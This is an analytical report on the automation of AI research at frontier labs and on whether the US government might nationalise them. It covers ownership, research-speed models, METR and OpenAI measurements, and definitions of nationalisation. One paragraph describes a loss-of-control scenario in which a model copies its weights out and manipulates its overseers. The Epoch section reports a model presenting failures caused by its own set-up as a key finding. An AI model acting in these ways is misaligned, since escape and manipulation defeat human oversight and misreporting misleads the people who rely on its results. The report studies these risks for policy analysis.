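# Automated AI research to 2030 without nationalised labs: how it could happen and what could prevent it

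## Frontier labs, automated research and the origin of the question

A handful of private companies in the United States, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2024, officials, researchers and the heads of those firms have argued over how long the government will leave AI development in the firms' hands. Some expect AI to end up in a state project because of its military uses, as the atomic bomb did in the 1940s. Others expect the firms to stay private while the government gains more say over what they build and who may use it. The argument has become more pressing because AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems.

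### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. To train a model, the lab passes enormous quantities of text, code and other data through it on many thousands of specialised chips, and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its answers improve. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights, including by theft, can run the model without the lab's help if they have enough chips.

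Testing overlaps with training. Staff measure what the model can do and look especially for dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The labs largely set their own testing schedules. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compared the schedules in their published safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute", a measure of computing work that also counts gains from better algorithms. Anthropic's called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

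The lab's own engineers and researchers then start using the model, often before anyone outside has seen it. Finally, the lab releases it, either widely or to a limited group. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the general public because of its skill at cyberattacks, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Anthropic made that decision itself, but the main dispute between labs and officials has since become who should hold release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available.

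### Who owns the labs and what they depend on

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the buyers did not get control of the company. According to Zinner's analysis of the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. All the ordinary voting shares together carry the other 49.9%. The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four. The trustees are meant to be independent people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express). Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but neither has a vote on general matters.

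OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the non-profit took a 26% stake (Ámbito, *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*). The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. Its OpenAI equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Microsoft is among the largest shareholders, and OpenAI is preparing for a possible share listing in 2027 (IBTimes Australia, *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets*).

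Google DeepMind is part of Google, so the shareholders of Alphabet, Google's listed parent, own it. A government that wanted only the lab would have to separate it from a much larger business. Meta also trains frontier models, as does xAI, which Elon Musk founded.

All of these companies need chips, data centres, electricity and skilled staff in quantities that few other industries match. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026), found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's October filing. A month later Zinner put the company's total contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for the same purposes, with $70.7 billion due within a year. The suppliers are often owners too. Seven companies bought Anthropic stock in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public one, and five of them, including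 Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Ámbito reported that Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in a single quarter of 2026, almost 11% of its total. A government that took over a lab would therefore also take on its financial obligations, and the lab's creditors include some of the largest companies in the country.

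The labs need some things that only a government can grant. The Cairo Review lists help with chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets, along with public contracts. Washington can withhold any of these without owning shares in the labs. On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). The labs also depend on their researchers, who can resign. A lab that lost its best people would keep its weights and leases but would struggle to make the next model, at least while people do most of the research.

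### Automated research and the interests of the state

Automating AI research means giving AI systems the work of a lab's researchers and engineers: proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. If this went far enough, AI systems would design and train their own successors with little or no human work, and the successors would do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software. Code is only one part of research, but the labs mean to automate the rest. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluded from Anthropic's filing that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the core of its business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

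Governments' most immediate reason to care is cyber operations, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. The Cairo Review cites press reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Models with similar skill in biology could help people make weapons that now require rare expertise. Armed forces want the models for planning, logistics and targeting, and do not want a supplier to decide which uses are acceptable. Rivalry with China makes all these concerns more pressing. Trump said at his November news conference that the AI race had "no third place", with the United States first and China second.

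Loss of control is the remaining worry, and the one most closely tied to automated research. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a sufficiently capable model could escape human control before its release, or even during training. It might copy its weights to computers outside the company, manipulate the people overseeing it, or speed up AI research until humans could no longer follow it. These possibilities show a weakness in any rule that applies only when a model goes on sale. A lab that automates its research could make large advances with models it never releases, and officials might learn of them late. Model weights could also be stolen. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that labs may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help.

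### How the question arose

The current debate goes back to 4 June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people can, was only a few years away. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could be trusted with a technology of such military importance. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

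Aschenbrenner thought the government might literally nationalise the labs, but he considered it more likely that they would come to resemble Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that work closely with the Pentagon, perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. His forecast could therefore come true even if the labs stay entirely privately owned. Critics first challenged his timetable. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Kannegieter objected that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's forecast is still open because it runs to the end of 2028.

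In August 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis published a rival forecast. They agreed that national security concerns would lead the government to intervene, but thought a single state-run programme unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. The industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and its largest companies had built their long-term plans around AI. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to adopt one measure after another as worries grew. They sorted the possible measures into thirteen groups, ranging from closer oversight and limits on customers to security rules for staff and government shareholdings. They called this gradual intervention soft nationalisation and regarded a full takeover as a last resort, though they warned against confidence in any one scenario.

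Aschenbrenner and his critics at Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke, both foresaw private companies under heavy state influence, but they disagreed about consolidation. Aschenbrenner expected the labs to merge into one national effort with one chain of command, whereas Cheng and Katzke expected several labs to go on competing, each under tighter control.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) brought the idea of a national project to Congress on 19 November 2024. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to examine the security effects of trade with China, and it can only advise. All twelve members approved the report. The first of its ten key recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities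 across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Matching human ability and surpassing the best humans are different thresholds, and the people running such a programme would need to know which one was the goal.

The Manhattan Project was the secret, army-run wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the comparison led many readers to think of a takeover. The Commission's proposals were much milder. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that moves defence orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The labs would have kept their owners and become favoured contractors. In its next annual report, the Commission asked for another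 sweeping initiative, this time centred on quantum technology, as Breaking Defense reported in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

Nationalisation became a subject of ordinary politics in 2026. Early in the year the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned that an industry that took people's jobs and also snubbed the military would bring nationalisation on itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought that AGI might be better as a government project, but added that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Futurism collected both remarks in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Altman's comment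 should be treated with some caution because he runs one of the companies that a government would take over.

In June Trump told reporters that he was open to the public holding a share of the AI companies. Lichtenberg noted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) that this put him close to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. In July it emerged that Altman had suggested the government take a 5% stake in OpenAI, provided its main rivals gave up the same. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, the talks were at an early stage and any deal would need the approval of Congress. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), Kalash considered outright seizure unlikely in most democracies, but argued that nationalisation had already begun if the word covers equity stakes, subsidies and security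 vetoes. By November the journalist Spencer Ackerman was urging the American left to demand full expropriation with almost no compensation, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026).

The US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and in late November 2026 Trump mused about taking one in Nvidia as well, Mint reported in *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). By early December 2026 the government had not nationalised any frontier lab or taken a comparable stake in one.

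Over the four years to 2030, AI systems will probably do much more of the research at frontier labs. Will governments take over the labs by then, and what would have to be true for them not to?

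## How AI speeds up AI research, and how far it has gone

A government can respond only to advances it has time to notice, so the speed of automated research can affect who ends up controlling the labs. That speed depends on how much improvements in AI accelerate further research and how much of the research AI already does.

### The research loop

Research at a frontier lab runs in a cycle. Someone proposes a change, perhaps to the mix of training data or to the way a model learns from its errors, and engineers write the code for it. They try it first on a small model, because a full training run can occupy much of a company's chips for months. Most ideas fail, so the team tests only the remaining ones at larger scale and puts the few that still help into the next big model. Throughout, senior researchers decide which questions deserve time and chips, a skill that people in the field call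 research taste.

The feedback begins when developers use the new model to help build its successor. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI also sorted the work of its coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) into six phases, from choosing a research direction to communicating the findings. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, use had grown in every phase since January, but writing code still accounted for by far the most. Agents rarely did high-level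 planning.

This unevenness limits the overall speedup. If AI makes half of a team's work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, a project that took 100 days takes 55. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50. Because the remaining human steps are the bottleneck, a lab that automates the last few could speed up abruptly after years of modest gains.

### The arithmetic of the feedback

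Economists who study research use a simple equation for its pace. Let A be the level of a lab's software, meaning how much capability it gets out of a given stock of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

Doubling research labour, L, multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as the easy ones run out. With human researchers, L grows only as fast as the lab can hire.

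Full automation changes this, because the researchers are now software too. If the number of chips stays fixed, software that is twice as good gives the lab twice as much AI labour, so A can take the place of L:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If it is smaller, progress continues but slows down, because ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. λ can be above one, even though twice as many people rarely do more than twice the work, because better software can make the AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous.

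In this example, β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| Case | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| λ = 0.7 | 1.23 | 39 months | about 15 years |
| λ = 1.2, but labour's exponent cut to 0.72 | 1.21 | 34 months | about 14 years |

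Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. The lab completes them in under three years with λ at 1.2, but needs fifteen years with λ at 0.7. In the fast case, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 46 months, which is impossible. At some point the lab would hit a limit that the equation leaves out, such as how much any software can get from a given chip.

The last row allows for the need to run experiments. AI researchers can think of many changes to a training method, but testing them takes chips. Suppose labour accounts for only 0.6 of λ and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest. If the lab gets no new chips, the effective exponent falls from 1.2 to 0.72, which is below β. The fast case then becomes a slow one, even though the AI researchers are as good as before.

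Labs are buying chips as fast as they can, so assuming a fixed supply makes the slow cases too slow. If computing power for experiments grew in step with the software, the full 1.2 would apply again. A lab that relied on new chips to keep the loop going would also be easier for a government to watch, because it would need data centres and power stations, which take years to build.

### What researchers think the numbers are

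Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, so they estimate their ratio from history by counting how many times a field's software doubled in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A ratio above one points to acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated a ratio of about 0.8 for a chess program and about 1.4 for computer vision in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), with wide margins of error.

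In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson of the research organisation Forethought concluded that the ratio for AI software could well be above one. In a follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that full automation had about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten. Their range includes both the three-year and the fifteen-year case above.

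Labs hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell from their history which of the two produced the progress. Whitfill and Wu tried to separate the two effects in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline calculation implied that extra labour can substitute for missing chips. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to keep pace with the size of the newest models, labour and chips became complements, meaning that more of one helped little without more of the other.

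Much of the dispute is about that assumption about experiments. People who expect fast progress point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that a researcher with good judgement needs fewer experiments. Sceptics answer that some methods work on small models but fail on large ones, so labs can't avoid expensive tests. OpenAI named computing power as a constraint that could tighten as other bottlenecks ease. A firmer answer would require a lab to add AI labour while keeping its number of chips constant, and no lab has a commercial reason to do so.

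### Time horizons

The most widely quoted measure of progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its success rate crosses 50%.

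The time horizon of the best public models was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend, because few test tasks are long enough to challenge the latest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for a single model.

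Models did poorly on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a lab can hand over three days of any employee's work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The cause is probably that labs train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task many times and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

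The writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have relied far too heavily on time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used data that OpenAI and Google had published about agents doing the companies' work to estimate how long a task agents could complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, the latter adjusted for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave lengths 33 times greater than OpenAI's figure and 41 times greater than Google's.

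Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field might finish up to ten times sooner. Exponential growth would also close a 33-fold gap in about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's current rate. Naam's more serious objection is that the figure for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, horizons will keep getting longer while research speeds up much less.

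### Measurements inside the labs

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's new code in June 2026 and more than 90% by September, according to the company's October filing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a line count measures quantity and not quality.

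In September, Anthropic tried to measure the rest of the research by publishing an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate the work. By this method, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, while more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none had reached AL5.

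Moving from 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but the result is open to doubt because Anthropic chose the records and its own models gave the ratings. The index also measures how staff divide the work, not how quickly the research advances. Anthropic explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it publishes such figures so the public and governments can follow what happens inside the labs, and that it plans to allow checks by outside evaluators. In August about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, so human staff could hardly have followed each one.

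OpenAI has published the most detail on how often agents succeed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is therefore a few hours, well short of METR's 27 hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

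OpenAI's researchers value their AI agents highly. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest-using tenth used $23,000 or more. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken at face value, this means six people with agents can do about as much as ten without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The question was hypothetical, but the gain it implies is far smaller than the growth in spending.

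People also still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Staff who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited all of the ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

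### METR's estimate of the speed-up

All of these figures concern the work that goes into research, but METR tried to measure the results. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they had access to test scores for unreleased models and data on training, and held about fifteen interviews. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, and Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

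The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Most of the gain came from AI assisting people, and AI had made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

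In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, and had already asked Anthropic in May for larger samples and better questions. The two figures are still compatible, because if AI makes 55% of the work twelve times faster and the rest no faster, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast.

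The estimate drew several objections. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. He got a speed-up of about 1.4 times after allowing for that jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the only part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left unredacted. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes both arguments. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

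Progress also looks slower across the industry than at Anthropic alone. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, which may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI calculated that its frontier models had gained 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, though the overlap between the two periods hides some of the difference.

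Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR saw no shortage of chips, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the review and is not confident in that finding. On the evidence so far, AI has very probably made research at Anthropic about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It is much less clear whether the gain will compound, because a single doubling of speed is equally consistent with the fast and slow cases.

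### Research judgement

If taste in choosing and interpreting experiments is the last part of AI research that needs humans, automating it would matter more than another rise in coding scores. Epoch AI tested models on something close to this by giving them tasks that its staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

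In the October round the two leading models averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. A human researcher who made that mistake would mislead colleagues, and an automated lab could repeat it thousands of times before anyone noticed.

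The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including newer ones, met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about any index that uses a model to rate its own company's work.

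Epoch's tasks differ from frontier AI research, and the test covers one small organisation. But the result agrees with METR's and with what OpenAI's researchers report. All three suggest that judgement is AI's main weakness, though they don't show that it will remain so. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

### How much time a government would have

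The fast and slow courses look much alike at first. In the worked example, the first two doublings take 11 months with λ at 1.2 and 13 months with λ at 0.7. No existing measurement could detect this two-month difference, given that METR's own range runs from 1.3 to 3. After four years, the slow course has produced five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, while the fast course passed a 1,000-fold improvement more than a year earlier. Officials could therefore spend the first year or more, when they would have the most time to act, without knowing which course they were on.

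Anthropic's experience shows that a company can take months to recognise that AI has sped up its research past a warning threshold. The company had promised stronger security and closer monitoring by the time AI doubled the pace of its research progress. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, partly because the company's model at the time could not do research in key areas. Anthropic stated in its August risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it said the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic then acknowledged in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold. This was about four months after July,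 even though the company was cooperative and had expert reviewers on the premises.

The acceleration shows up most clearly in the scores of three models that Anthropic had trained since the summer and not released, so officials who watched only public models would have seen less of it. In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the labs.

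Some forecasters now expect the fast course. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had thought an AI able to take over AI research would most likely arrive around 2030, but he moved his median to 2027 after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating that date as the baseline. These forecasts depend heavily on a single report, METR's, whose best evidence is secret, and small changes in an assumed growth rate move the date by years.

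On a slow course, a government would have time to pass a law, see how the labs respond and amend it. At least one presidential election would fall before the software had improved 32-fold. Most of the growth would also depend on new chips and power, which officials can see and count. On a fast course, the tenth doubling would take about seven weeks. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a review on that scale would be out of date before it was finished.

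## What counts as nationalising a lab

If officials thought AI research was moving too fast to leave to the labs, they could intervene in many ways, and people call almost all of them nationalisation. Under Kalash's broad definition, nationalisation is already under way, while others use the word only for a full takeover. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every event of the next four years and still disagree about whether governments had nationalised AI.

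### The powers behind the word

Shares normally give their owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote in choosing its board, but a company can separate the two, as Anthropic has done by giving Amazon and Google no general vote. A government could likewise hold a valuable stake in a lab and have no say in how it is run. It could also hold a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain major decisions. The U.S. government obtained one in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, the government owns no equity in U.S. Steel but can block plant closures and some other decisions.

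A government can also appoint a company's managers without buying the company. In 2008 federal regulators took charge of the failing mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives.

Directing research means deciding what a lab's scientists work on and what the next large model is for. At a frontier lab this mostly means allocating chips, since a team can't test its ideas without them. A government could direct research through managers it appointed or by putting its own officials in charge, as it did in wartime, when officials ran seized factories whose owners kept their shares.

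The other powers are narrower. A government that holds a copy of the weights can run an existing model on its own computers, even for purposes the lab has refused, but it has no say over the next model. Officials exercised some release authority in June 2026, when OpenAI delayed the wide launch of a model at the administration's request (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*). That authority does not cover models that a lab uses only for its own research. First call on capacity puts government work ahead of other customers' work in the queue for a lab's chips. A veto over uses lets officials forbid a particular application or customer. Labs also claim a veto when they refuse military uses, which was the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

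### Soft and total nationalisation

Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024) defines total nationalisation in the traditional way, as the government turning a private company or industry into a public asset and taking full ownership and control. Soft nationalisation is the gradual alternative. The paper describes thirteen sets of measures, which it calls policy levers, and most sets range from ordinary regulation to something close to government command. Officials would combine measures from several sets in response to events.

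Three invented scenarios illustrate the idea. In the mildest, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of leading researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US government responds by restricting where key researchers may work and travel, and by stationing officials inside the labs. In the second, set in late 2029, US intelligence agencies learn that China has made a breakthrough in drone swarms that fight without human control. The government then puts its representatives on the labs' boards, requires security clearances and makes the labs devote substantial resources to military AI.

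The government buys a company outright only in the third scenario, set in 2035. The company is a biotechnology start-up whose AI can design viruses to target particular ethnic groups. The government pays the shareholders the current value of their stock, moves the staff into a national agency and bans similar private research. Cheng and Katzke do not claim that any of these scenarios is likely, and even the last one leaves the general-purpose AI labs in private hands.

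The soft nationalisation framework describes gradual change well, but the term covers too much. Readers who commented on the essay objected that government contracts and some kinds of oversight are not nationalisation, because most American industries are heavily regulated. One author agreed that the label "definitely breaks down on a case-by-case basis". The term therefore does not establish the point at which a government has nationalised a lab.

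### A definition that events can test

Here, nationalisation means that the state takes majority ownership of a lab or takes control of its research from its owners. Either step ends private development. A majority owner can replace the board, so the private shareholders can pursue their plans only as long as the government allows it. If the government directs the research instead, the shareholders may keep their shares and even their profits, but they no longer decide what the company builds.

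"Majority" has to mean a majority of the votes, because shares without votes, however many, would give the government only a claim on profits. At Anthropic, a majority of the votes would still not give the government control of the board, because it would also have to displace the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

"Direction" has to mean that officials decide what the lab trains. Forbidding a training run restricts the lab but doesn't take over its research. A defence contract doesn't meet the test as long as the lab can turn it down and most of its chips go to work that its owners chose. Aschenbrenner's forecast could therefore count as nationalisation or not, depending on how it came true. Labs that came to resemble Lockheed Martin would still be private, but labs merged under one government chain of command would be nationalised, even if their shareholders kept all their shares.

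The table lists a mild and a strong measure from each of Cheng and Katzke's thirteen sets and shows whether the strong one meets the definition.

| Set of levers | Mild measure | Strong measure | Is the strong measure nationalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key data | Officials stationed in the lab | No |
| Management | Government advisers | State choice of executives | Yes, if they run the research for the state |
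| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of lab teams into a federal agency | Yes |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on large training runs | Only beside a state project |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | State agency as sole distributor | No |
| Uses | Reports of misuse | State agency decides all uses | No |
| Computing power | Reports on chips | State ownership of major clusters | Only if the state also sets the research |
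| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory state employment | Yes |
| Research information | Secrecy for some research | State ownership of intellectual property | No |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory outside audits | No |
| Containment | Isolated test computers | Federal off switch | No |
| Shareholding | Stake of 10% to 25% | Full buyout | Yes |
| Profits and tax | Curbs on moving profits abroad | Cap on investors' returns | No |

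Seven of the thirteen sets contain nothing that would count as nationalisation, even if officials used them to the full. A government could use all seven at once and have enormous influence over a lab, but the lab would still be private.

### The case for looking at control instead

That last result is the best argument against the definition. Officials mostly want to know what a model can do, to keep it away from rivals and to stop dangerous releases, and they can do all of this without owning any shares. A government that held 51% of a lab's votes but left its managers alone would have less practical influence than one that owned no shares but could veto every release. The Cairo Review warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

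Other industries provide some evidence for this view. Scholars usually divide state shareholders into majority owners, which run their companies, and minority owners, which stay passive. As Sandler argues in *State Capitalism in America*, the Trump administration fits neither description. Its small stakes understate its power, because it also presses companies over where to invest and has used tariffs and export controls to influence firms such as Apple and Nvidia.

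Although the objection is right about power, a forecast needs an event that people can check. If nationalisation means growing control, it has already begun, and a prediction that it will happen by 2030 can't fail. Ownership is easier to count than control, which comes in degrees and has no obvious point at which it passes to the government. In a Reuters column, Mike Dolan cites the historian Nicholas Mulder, who has identified a fourth wave of nationalisations in a century, with governments taking half a trillion dollars in assets worldwide since 2020.

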